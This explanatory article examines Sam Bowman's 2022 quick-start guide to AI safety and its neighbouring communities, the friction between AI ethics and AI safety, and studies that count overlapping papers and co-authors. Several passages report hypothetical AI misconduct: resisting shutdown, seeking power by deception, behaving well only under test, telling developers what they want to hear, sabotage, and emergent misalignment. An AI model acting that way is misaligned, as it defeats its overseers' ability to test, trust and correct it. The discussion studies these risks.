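# Sam Bowman's 2022 guide to AI safety and its neighboring communities

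## The guide, its author and the comments on it

AI safety research aims to prevent future artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The field developed partly outside universities, among philosophers, donors and bloggers, so computer scientists who join it meet communities and ideas that have little to do with computer science. On 1 September 2022, Sam Bowman, a professor of language technology at New York University (NYU), posted a short guide to those communities, *AI Safety and Neighboring Communities: A Quick-Start Guide, as of Summer 2022*. It appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the field's informal discussion.

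The guide takes about seven minutes to read and consists almost entirely of nested bullet points. Its seven headings cover AI safety, effective altruism, longtermism, the rationalists, AGI optimism, AI ethics and AI governance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.) Under most headings, Bowman gives a one-sentence definition, a note on the connection to AI safety and a list of influential people and institutions. He wrote for machine-learning researchers, so he doesn't explain machine learning and instead describes what each community believes and who funds it.

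He also warns at the start that the guide "is inevitably going to be biased" by which parts of these communities he has met, and that it "will quickly become dated". Part of it was out of date about ten weeks later, when one of the main funders he names collapsed.

### Bowman's route into the field

Bowman's background is in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. His web page lists a 2016 Stanford PhD on early neural-network models of text and a post at NYU from which he is now on long-term leave.

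A year before the guide, Bowman had tried to interest NLP colleagues in AI safety by criticizing how they wrote. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argued that researchers who wanted to resist hype had started to understate what language systems could do. One of its examples is a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang fooled reading-comprehension systems with small automatic additions to the text. Later papers kept citing the result as a fact about current systems, although models from 2019 had already halved the error rate on the same tests. Bowman also randomly selected ten papers analyzing large language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a model from 2018.

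He thought this did damage in two ways. A company that sees its biased system working well for its purposes has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the system does not understand language, and will ignore them when they correctly call it harmful. And no one will prepare for dangerous abilities that experts have described as out of reach. Bowman observed that NLP researchers and researchers on long-term AI risk hardly interacted, even though the risk researchers were turning to language models and one foundation had put more than $200 million into their work. When he shared a draft on the Alignment Forum, a reader objected that hype had little to do with the problem, since academics routinely disparage older systems to make their own look better. Bowman conceded that he had described academics' motives too charitably.

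So Bowman was already familiar with AI ethics when he came to the subject. *Underclaiming* treats bias in deployed systems as a serious and unsolved problem. *Can Humanity Survive AI*, an article on the quarrel between the two camps, says Bowman has worked on reducing algorithmic bias and reviews papers for the main AI ethics conference. It also lists him as a signatory of the 2023 open letter on the risk of extinction from AI.

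In summer 2022 Bowman went on leave from NYU to work at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded the year before. He also started a research group at NYU on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its operators intend. He announced the group in an essay on NYU's site, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*, which shares several sentences with the guide. In it he estimates that the field has a couple of hundred researchers and about 0.1% of the money that goes into speeding AI up. He also imagines a sceptical colleague asking whether this is all just effective altruism, or "Those Weird Rationalists", or Peter Thiel. He replies that effective altruism influenced him somewhat and the others did not, and that the basic premise deserves attention whatever the history of the "confusing mess of communities" that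 surrounds it and that the guide describes.

Bowman was closer to effective altruism (EA) than that reply suggests. In a forum comment from around spring 2022, he called himself "an EA AI prof", and his web page still urges visitors to join Giving What We Can, a charitable-pledge organization that he lists in the guide among EA's main institutions. In another comment, he complained that "clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the case for concern were putting academics off. That complaint is probably the best clue to why the guide's tone is dry and at times a little rude about his own side.

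Bowman led the NYU group until 2024. MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, says in its profile *Sam Bowman* that he now leads a research group at Anthropic on AI alignment and welfare, with a focus on evaluation.

### The case for worrying

The longest entry is the one on AI safety. Bowman defines it as the research project of ensuring that progress in AI does not lead to a civilization-ending catastrophe, and treats "AI alignment", "AI existential safety" and "AI x-risk" as synonyms. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of something comparably bad and lasting. He acknowledges that "AI safety", the most common label, is extremely vague, and that many projects that have little to do with catastrophe also use it.

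Bowman's argument starts from the possibility that future systems will reason and plan in the real world much faster or better than people. He doubts that plain text generators will get there, but thinks that systems built cheaply on top of them might. People could easily make such a system dangerous by accident, because a system that pursues almost any simple goal hard enough has reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather power and resources, by deception or force if necessary. His toy example is a machine that computes pi to ever more digits and eventually needs all the sun's energy to continue. In the NYU essay, he gives a more familiar example, in which a system that really maximizes a product's profits would find it useful to coerce the customers and overpower the regulators.

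Knowing what people value would not fix this, since a system can understand human norms and have no reason to act on them. Testing might not reveal the problem either, because a capable enough system could tell that it was still in a laboratory and behave well until it was in a position to do otherwise. In an example from the NYU essay, developers train a language model to be truthful by rating its answers. A model with little grasp of its situation will probably learn something like "try to tell the truth". A model that understands who its developers are may learn to tell them what they already believe, and tests graded by the same developers would not distinguish the two models. Finally, Bowman argues, people probably could not stop a superhuman planner single-mindedly pursuing a dangerous goal, because an internet connection alone would give it many ways to gain power, such as cyberattacks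 on banks.

Bowman's argument depends heavily on the assumption that such a system pursues its goals "arbitrarily well". The pi machine is dangerous because no number of digits is ever enough. The guide, a seven-minute read in bullet points, does not settle whether systems that people actually build will pursue anything so relentlessly. In *Underclaiming*, Bowman had already written that none of these arguments was conclusive, though simple attempts to refute them had all failed, and that the picture of one machine acting alone on a trivial goal was unrealistic. His earlier statement on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, assumes much less and does not require a scheming machine. It says that companies will keep putting AI into high-stakes settings without conclusive evidence that it is robust, and that some of the resulting accidents could be catastrophic.

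Bowman then reports a consensus within the field that the risks could become concrete within roughly 4 to 25 years and carry a more than 10% chance of a global catastrophe. Counting from the guide's date, that period began in September 2026 and ends in 2047. The figures reflect the beliefs of people who had chosen to work on the problem. Those who thought the danger negligible mostly worked on something else, so the consensus is weaker evidence than it sounds.

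If the argument is right, humanity could stop all work toward AGI worldwide, which Bowman considers plausibly undesirable or impossible. (In the NYU essay he adds that a halt would take unprecedented global coordination and surveillance.) Otherwise it has to do three very difficult things:

1. develop robust techniques for aligning AGI with the values and goals of its operators;
2. make sure that every group that could plausibly build AGI understands those techniques and uses them;
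3. govern the operators themselves, so that what they do with AGI is good for humanity as a whole.

The first of these is a machine-learning problem and the other two are political, though Bowman later contrasts AI safety with more political neighbors.

Bowman includes one question about whether the risk has anything to do with sentience or consciousness, and his whole answer is "No." This still describes the argument accurately, since a planner need not feel anything to be dangerous. His own group now studies AI welfare as well. His work has also moved from outlining the danger to measuring it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described a six-month effort at Anthropic to assess the risk of sabotage by one of its models, Claude Opus 4. The effort produced a 60-page report with nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm, and Bowman said that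 without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things".

Bowman's list of the field's core community has thirteen people and seven institutions, and he describes it as subjective and contentious. It includes his employer and three of the eight people he thanks for comments on a draft. Several of the listed institutions were young. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Anthropic and Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center both started in 2021, and Redwood Research scaled up that year.

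Much of this has changed since 2022. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute the same year. Open Philanthropy, the funder on the list, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Bowman names Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky for the years before deep learning took off, along with two institutions, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute closed in April 2024 after the university's philosophy faculty declined to renew its staff's contracts.

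### The neighbors

Bowman defines effective altruism (EA) as a line of research and a social movement that aims to do the most good it can with limited money and time. Effective altruists look for problems that get little attention relative to the good one can do by working on them. Global catastrophes often fit that description, so EA money and EA-minded programmers moved toward AI risk. Bowman adds that many in the movement are smug about having funded pandemic preparedness before COVID. He also corrects a misconception about Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, saying they were briefly adjacent to the movement a decade earlier but never especially active in it.

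Bowman lists Sam Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund among EA's influential people and institutions. This part of the guide has aged the worst. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy the next day. A year later, a jury convicted him of fraud.

The fund appears again in the discussion of longtermism, the ethical view that consequences matter equally whenever they occur, so our influence on the potentially huge number of future people should be central to our decisions. Bowman had already remarked that longtermism had some of the "weirdest optics" of all these communities, because so much of its explicit funding came from a crypto billionaire. He notes that the view is disproportionately common among AI safety people, but he holds that it has no deep connection to AI safety. A catastrophe within 25 years would hit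 people who are alive now, and almost any reasonable ethics counts that as a huge problem. This argument is right at the odds he quotes, but if the odds were, say, one in a hundred thousand, the case for making AI risk a top priority would depend much more on people not yet born, and longtermism would start to matter.

The rationalists, whom Bowman also calls "the Rats", are a social group that tries to apply reason and science as thoroughly as possible to everyday life and big decisions. Their connection to AI safety is mostly through individual people. Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI safety early on, helped to start the subculture, and the Center for Applied Rationality ran workshops that pushed participants hard to work on AI risk, so a fair number of long-serving safety researchers entered the field that way. Bowman posted the guide on LessWrong, the rationalists' own site, and describes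 their customs for newcomers: blunt requests instead of hints, explicit probabilities and bets in ordinary conversation, and an interest in polyamory, meal-replacement drinks and experimental sleep schedules.

AGI optimism is more an outlook than a community. Its adherents believe that aligned AGI would lead to a galaxy-spanning utopia without scarcity and would be humanity's greatest achievement. Bowman says the view is somewhat common within AI safety and compatible with worry about alignment, though he sees an obvious tension between the two. He also says it played a part in the founding of both OpenAI and DeepMind and caused much of the friction among their leaders.

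Bowman defines AI ethics as the research and political project of minimizing the harms of present and near-future AI and sharing its benefits broadly. He also calls it responsible AI or the FAccT community, after the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. He says its research questions overlap modestly with those of AI safety.

The last entry covers long-term AI governance, which means building institutions and policies in today's governments that improve the odds of AI progress going well. Bowman considers it arguably a subset of AI safety, but with very different skills and much less cultural weirdness, because its members work closely with officials. The skills may be less separate than he implies, since Mau (2022) argued four days later that AI governance needs technical work. Bowman reports that a popular view in this community was that nobody yet understood the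 problem well enough for sweeping regulation to be productive. Its members concentrated on building expertise inside governments, preventing arms races over military AI and making smaller policy changes that would encourage safety research. Helen Toner, one of the key people he names, was among the OpenAI directors who dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. She left the board when he returned a few days later.

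### Two comments

The guide got a modest reception. It scored 76 points on LessWrong, where an essay on "shard theory" from the same week reached 262. It drew two comments, one of them from Bowman. Even so, as of mid-2024 the guide ranked second by score among his posts.

A reader suggested adding Jade Leung to the people listed under governance. For the AI safety entry, the same reader proposed John Wentworth, Steven Byrnes and Vanessa Kosoy, whose work the reader described as interesting and much discussed. The reader also expressed excitement about shard theory, which explains human values as a collection of context-dependent drives that grow out of past rewards. Bowman replied on 4 September that he would keep his own overview of alignment but defer on governance. The guide therefore now lists Leung but none of the other three.

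All three are known mainly for theory, while Bowman's list leans toward company labs and groups that, like his own, run experiments on neural networks. A theorist would have defined the core of the field differently. His reply also suggests that he was more confident about alignment, his own field, than about governance, where he conceded at once. Neither comment mentions AI ethics, so that entry never got the same public check.

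## What the guide says about AI ethics

Sam Bowman gives AI ethics fewer than 200 words, and it is the only one of his seven entries that lists no influential people or institutions. He makes four claims about it:

1. A "small but non-trivial minority" of its questions overlap with those of AI safety, and a lot of its technical work deals with alignment.
2. Its members stress political work and the setting of norms, and they tend to be openly on the left and adversarial toward big tech.
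3. AI safety people, including those in AI governance, try to stay away from contentious political topics and to build coalitions.
4. This difference follows from the problems themselves. American or European rules can do a lot about most present harms, but they can't stop a lab somewhere else from causing a catastrophe, and they may hold back the most careful labs.

These are one participant's impressions. Bowman offers no figures for any of them, and he wrote them while working at an AI company.

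### A model that produces toxic text

Toxic text is a good example of the overlap. Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, and some produce slurs or threats even when the prompt is harmless. Researchers in both communities worked on this problem before 2022 but described it differently.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (FAccT 2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues trace harmful text from language models to the training data and the people who write it. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. Another dataset's creators removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which Bender and colleagues think also reduced the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people.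 They recommend choosing training data deliberately, documenting it, and spending much more money on both. They doubt that anyone can define harmful text neutrally, and call the attempt to turn such shifting notions into algorithms "necessarily political". *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) also groups toxic language with discrimination and exclusion.

To an alignment researcher, the same slur means that the model isn't doing what its designers or users want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) list toxic text, falsehoods and unhelpful answers as signs of misalignment. To correct these, they had people rank the model's outputs and then trained it toward the kind that ranked higher, without having to change the web text it first learned from. People preferred the outputs of a small model trained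 this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, and toxic output fell.

Paul Christiano explained the division of labor in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He argued that a chatbot that says offensive things against its maker's wishes is misaligned, and is a useful test case for techniques that might one day prevent an AI takeover. But as an alignment researcher, he took no position on what chatbots should be allowed to say, and left that to developers, customers and legislators. He also worried that people annoyed by very bland chatbots would turn against alignment research itself.

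Bowman's remark about technical work seems right, since a researcher could run the same experiment under either description. But the two accounts differ on who decides what counts as toxic, and that choice can change the results. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic and measured perplexity for three of them. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. With one technique, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English associated with white Americans, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's perplexity was already about three times higher on African-American English than on white-associated English. At the strongest setting of another technique, it was almost 400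 times higher.

Xu and colleagues blame the way the training examples were labeled. Annotators often misjudged African-American English as toxic, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities, so the models learned to avoid both the dialect and mentions of minorities. The methods had worked if judged only on toxicity. An alignment researcher could reply that the designers also wanted a model that works for Black users, and that the training had pursued the wrong objective. I think that reply is fair, but someone first has to notice who the objective leaves out, and people in AI ethics had taken on that work.

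A later finding connects toxicity more directly to the dangers that AI safety people worry about. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal feature, a "toxic persona", that is especially effective at causing this. But toxic web text alone is probably not enough to cause it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that further training on human-written documents did not reliably produce the effect, while artificial instruction-and-response pairs derived from the same content did.

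One shared problem isn't enough to tell how large Bowman's "minority" of overlapping questions is. Researchers have since examined the size of this overlap, including Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

### Who avoids politics

Bender and colleagues would hardly object to their community being called political, since they argue that any definition of harmful text agrees with some people's views and not others'. Bowman's description of his own side is more debatable, because forming a coalition that includes AI companies is also a political choice. Three weeks before the guide, in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander asked his audience to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" that goes to the same parties. He said AI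 safety worked like that, with two of its biggest teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. He then set out the case for being hostile to AI companies and agitating for regulation.

Some people in AI safety openly kept their distance from AI ethics as a tactic. One commenter on Casper's *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, a reply to Christiano, advised safety people to set themselves apart from the "annoying scolds and culture warriors" whom AI developers disliked. Another answered that researchers often see such positioning as vaguely dishonest or too political, and that people should simply agree with good work and disagree with bad work.

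Other participants explained the quarrel differently. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, a Vox article from 10 August, described alignment as the problem of AI bias on a terrifyingly large scale. She pointed out that climate researchers who study present warming don't usually condemn those who study its long-term effects. A reply posted under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum rejected the comparison. Its author held that bias is a bounded problem, whereas a misaligned AI could do almost anything, and feared that politicization would be even worse than an unconcerned public. The author still wanted the two sides to cooperate, and saw a warning in Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, one of the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers, because a company that wouldn't listen to concerns about racism was even less likely to listen to stranger ones.

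### The strategic argument

Bowman explains the difference in political strategy in two sentences. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

- A lab anywhere in the world could cause the catastrophe that AI safety people fear.
- Rules in the US or the EU alone don't stop dangerous work elsewhere.
- Such rules could slow the most careful labs and let less careful ones overtake them.
- For most present harms, American and European rules can make a big difference.
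- So AI ethics people have reason to fight for regulation at home, while AI safety people have reason to avoid political fights and build coalitions.

Bowman doesn't write out the last step. He says only that the difference "isn't an accident".

The limits of national law matter less if the leading labs fall under it. Bowman's list of core safety institutions includes three AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and DeepMind is British but owned by Google. American law could therefore reach much of the work that worried him. In his NYU essay, Bowman says that even significant regulation in the US or EU would be unlikely to set back global progress by more than a couple of years. But if the danger could be as little as four years away, as the guide reports, that delay would be very valuable to a field with a couple of hundred researchers. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja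 Grace (2022) suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any temporary delay as no delay at all.

Alexander returned to the question in December 2025, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that the US had about ten times as much computing power as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to his essay, Alexander argued that the American advantage could range from 1.7-fold to thirtyfold depending on export controls on chips. If so, one country's rules can slow labs in another without a treaty.

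Rules can also spread, because a company may follow a large market's rules everywhere if that is cheaper than maintaining two versions of a product, though this won't restrain a lab that never sells there. Grace points out that countries can also reach similar rules separately. For example, human cloning and the genetic modification of people could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues them, and China imprisoned a researcher who had edited babies' genes. AI may be harder to restrain, since its commercial rewards are larger and arrive sooner.

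Bowman's worry about careful labs is a stronger argument against voluntary restraint than against law. If activists shame companies into slowing down, the most conscientious companies will slow down most. A law applies to every company in its jurisdiction, and those that already test their models thoroughly have the least to change. Under a law, his worry holds only if the careless labs are abroad. Even then, the burden might be small. *Contra Scott* gives Alexander's estimate as 1–2% of training costs at most, although the cost of delays inside a company is harder to estimate than the cost of the tests themselves.

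Grace examines the race itself with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units and nobody wins anything. The expected results are:

| | Other player holds back | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
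| **You hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

With these payoffs, the best choice is to do whatever the other player does, unless the chance of disaster is below 45%. At the 10% that Bowman quotes, building is the best choice whatever the other player does. But Grace made the payoffs up, and extinction is surely more than ten times as bad as the cost of building an AI. If a disaster lowers each player's payoff by more than 80 units, holding back is again the best response to a player who holds back, even at 10%.

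In a game like this, each player needs assurance that the other will hold back. Bowman's premises are therefore a much better argument for seeking an international agreement than for avoiding politics. A treaty restricting AI would be highly contentious, and a government that can't regulate its own labs would have little to offer in negotiations. Grace adds that if fear of China were the only thing keeping the US from restraining its labs, China would be in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

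Bowman's conclusion depends on the further assumption that partisan campaigning would make a later agreement harder. This is plausible, since an agreement that one party strongly opposes may not survive the next election. The governance community's other reason for caution was that the problem was still too poorly understood, and this reason weakens as people learn more.

Casper doubts that people working on AI safety have to choose between local and global work. Laws against discriminatory AI require definitions of harm and ways for victims to seek redress, and he expects the resulting bureaucracy to help block risky systems later. Some present harms also cross borders. American law can stop a lender from giving women lower credit limits than equally qualified men, but Bender and colleagues also ask whether flood victims in Sudan should bear the environmental harm caused by English-language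 models.

### What each side holds against the other

Bowman mentions "some tension" but doesn't report AI ethics researchers' objections to AI safety. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected both sides' complaints after a public quarrel in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but critics in AI ethics objected that it focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

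The best-known complaint is that the focus on existential risk distracts regulators, academics and funders from those harms. Critics add that this focus benefits AI companies, because talk of extinction makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. They accuse AI safety people of assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. They also describe the field as a narrow group of highly educated, mostly white and affluent men, who are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first. Some trace the field's ideas back to eugenics. Some researchers say that companies penalized them for raising present harms and now spend money on AI safety's concerns.

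AI safety people complain in return that AI ethics researchers dismiss catastrophic risk without sound arguments, calling concern about it a fetish or a pseudo-religion. They regard nicknames such as "spicy autocorrect" as a way to avoid thinking about what language models might become. Some compare working only on present harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. They also think it is unfair to accuse them of a corrupt ideology, since a danger can be real whatever else the people warning about it believe.

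That last reply also counters the charge that talk of AI risk benefits companies, because a risk can be real even if companies profit from talk about it. It doesn't address the complaint about distraction, which concerns money and attention. Researchers have since tested that complaint in experiments.

Bristow and colleagues warn that their description of the two camps is stereotyped, and advise readers short of time to skip it and read the rebuttal. Many people hold views from both sides, and both sides support many of the same policies. But Bristow and colleagues also find real differences. One of the deepest is over whether continued progress will eventually make it possible to build agents that nobody can control. AI safety people generally expect that it will, while AI ethics people consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. Bowman's strategic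 argument assumes the danger is real, so it gives people who believe in the danger a reason to look beyond American and European law, but gives no such reason to those who don't, however global the threat would be.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways of handling the tension: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and joint work on shared problems with the remaining disagreements kept in the open. Bowman's entry comes closest to coexistence. He is civil about AI ethics, grants that some of the work overlaps, and gives each community a strategy suited to its own problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that coexistence can leave problems that belong partly to both fields unattended. One example is a model that becomes less toxic but can no longer interpret African-American English.

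## How far the research overlaps: counts of papers and co-authors

Researchers have tried to measure the overlap between AI ethics and AI safety by sorting thousands of papers and mapping who writes with whom. Their estimates range from under 2% to about 40% of papers, mostly because the researchers count different things as overlap.

### Two vocabularies

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. They kept every paper that matched at least one keyword from their lists of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "hate speech". In a test on 225 papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also matched many unrelated papers, so they used a language model to check the title and abstract of each remaining paper and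 remove those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers.

Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords from both lists. They classified papers that scored 1 as purely safety, those that scored 0 as purely ethics, and those in between as mixed. They counted 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers, with the mixed papers making up 9.5% of the total.

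That looks a lot like the small minority Bowman describes, but the count is rough. A paper that matches only one keyword can't count as mixed, whatever it is about. A paper on toxic text counts as pure ethics if its only match is "hate speech", and as mixed if it also mentions "human feedback". The safety list includes everyday words such as "testing" and "validation", so an ordinary fairness paper can be counted as mixed by accident. The first problem makes the count of mixed papers too low and the second makes it too high, and it's hard to tell which error is larger.

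The definition of safety matters even more. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years. They counted work as safety only if it dealt with highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, which is much closer to what Bowman meant. They compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers. The labels largely matched for ethics, but only 27.3% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers met the narrower definition, which leaves out general work on robustness and explanation.

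Of the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro counted as safety, 8.8% used ethics vocabulary. About 11% had even one sentence mentioning harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro wrote their paper to argue that AI safety neglects harm to Black people. Their rules usually assign work on social bias to ethics, which could make the results circular, so they also recorded each paper's vocabulary separately from its class. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in safety terms. Even papers showing that detoxifying language models harms speakers of African-American English described the harm in ethics terms.

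### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller's main result is about homophily in a co-author network, which links two researchers if they have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and Dev, Ema and Finn work on ethics. The safety researchers have all written with one another, which makes three links. Dev has written with Ema, and Ema with Finn, which makes two more. Chloe and Dev have also written together. Five of the six links stay within a group, so homophily is 83%.

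That figure is high only if it exceeds what chance would produce. Six people form 15 possible pairs, of which 6 are within a group, so on average 40% of randomly drawn links would fall within a group. If five of the six people worked on safety, the average would be 67%. For real networks, researchers usually estimate the chance level by keeping the links and randomly reassigning the group labels many times, or by keeping each person's number of links and randomly redrawing whom they connect to. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) makes a comparison of this kind for computer scientists and reports that White, East Asian and Indian researchers write with members of their own group more often than random mixing would predict.

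Roytburg and Miller limited their network to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample. They report that 83.1% of co-author links join two people in the same field (homophily). Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% go to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. Two kinds of random comparison gave significantly lower values.

They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This is hard to believe, because 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. The three percentages fit together almost exactly if 47% of links join two safety authors, 36% join two ethics authors and 17% join one of each, which leaves no links for a separate mixed group. The calculation can't have dropped the mixed authors either, because homophily would then be 100% by definition. A purely safety author and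 a purely ethics author can't have written a paper together, since its keywords would count toward both their scores.

The calculation most likely assigned each mixed author to one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller have since released their code, which should show whether it did. If so, 83.1% of links join people assigned to the same side, but many of those people have published on both. Random pairing would still keep only about half the links within a group (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.5, since safety authors would hold about 55% of the link ends), so the division is real.

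The size of the preference for co-authors from one's own group is less certain, because each author's label comes from the same papers that create the links. If two people have each written two papers, one of them together, much of the evidence for their labels is the same. Reassigning the labels at random removes this overlap, so the comparison counts the overlap's effect as part of the preference. Studies of race don't have this problem, since a researcher's race doesn't depend on whom they write with. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote apart.

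### Brokers and distances

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors leading from each safety author to each ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appear on 58.0% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers and is extremely fragile.

But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are randomly reassigned. People with many co-authors sit on the shortest chains between almost any two groups, so only about five percentage points are specific to safety and ethics. The evidence for fragility is weaker still. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share carried by the top 1% fell to zero, but the same happened with random labels. Homophily rises to 90.7% without the top 400, which is better evidence that well-connected authors connect the fields.

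They also measured how many pairs of authors can reach each other in a given number of steps, where each step leads from one person to a co-author:

| Steps allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If authors were labeled at random, 21.5% of cross-group pairs would be connected within five steps. The observed figure is 16.9%, which shows some separation. But two ethics authors are even less likely to be connected this closely than an ethics author and a safety author, perhaps because AI ethics draws on law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computing. By seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the within-group average is no longer statistically significant.

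Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which haven't gone through peer review and may duplicate conference papers. This is a serious omission because safety researchers develop many of their ideas online. Silva and Oduro also covered only conferences, and just 28 of their 2,182 safety papers dealt with controlling untrusted models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which are among the subjects closest to the catastrophe Bowman describes. Safety researchers who never submit to conferences probably have less contact with AI ethics than those who do, so both studies may make the fields look closer than they are.

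### The same problem, different questions

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, including unreviewed work. One annotator used titles and abstracts to sort the papers by the risks they address and the remedies they propose. The resulting scheme has 60 detailed kinds of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for papers from one field that fit a category from the other.

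Some concerns belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers deal with facial recognition, the management of workers by algorithm, data collected without consent, and automated decisions that people can't challenge. Safety papers deal with systems that improve themselves or collude with one another, and with outsiders who tamper with a system's reward signals. In seeking remedies, ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, while safety researchers almost never do.

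Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

| Shared risk | Emphasis in AI ethics | Emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems | Missing or useless explanations of decisions | Internal mechanisms, as a means of monitoring and control |
| Badly specified systems | Misunderstandings between people and AI | Wrong requirements and poor understanding of the system |
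| Unreliable benchmarks | Fairness of outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
| Undisclosed training data | Ownership and abusive content | Memorization and effects on ability |
| Distribution shift (new data unlike the training data) | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and tampering with rewards |

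The table helps explain how the two fields' problems can overlap more than their collaborations do. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. An ethics researcher may ask whether the applicant can understand the reason and act on it, and will look for a colleague who can run interviews. A safety researcher may trace the computation inside the model, and will look for another engineer. Silva and Oduro's figures are consistent with this example. Data from participants appear in 9.8% of ethics papers and 1.1% of safety papers, while 37.6% of safety papers and 2.2% of ethics papers analyze the inside of a model. The two researchers may even attend the same conference, since about two-thirds of ethics papers and nearly all safety papers appear at general machine-learning and language conferences.

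The overlap may also be growing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software that turns each document into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to documents with similar content. By this measure, the two fields have moved closer over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may simply be making scientific prose more uniform, though that wouldn't obviously explain why safety papers changed more than ethics papers. The texts may also have become more alike because both fields now write about chatbots, even if their questions haven't changed.

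### Mostly indifference

In October 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended their study to how papers treat the other field. They had a language model read each paper, in full where possible, and score it from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how seriously a paper takes up the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it connects the two fields' concerns. Their four modes follow from the scores:

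| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Joint work on shared problems | High | High | 59 |
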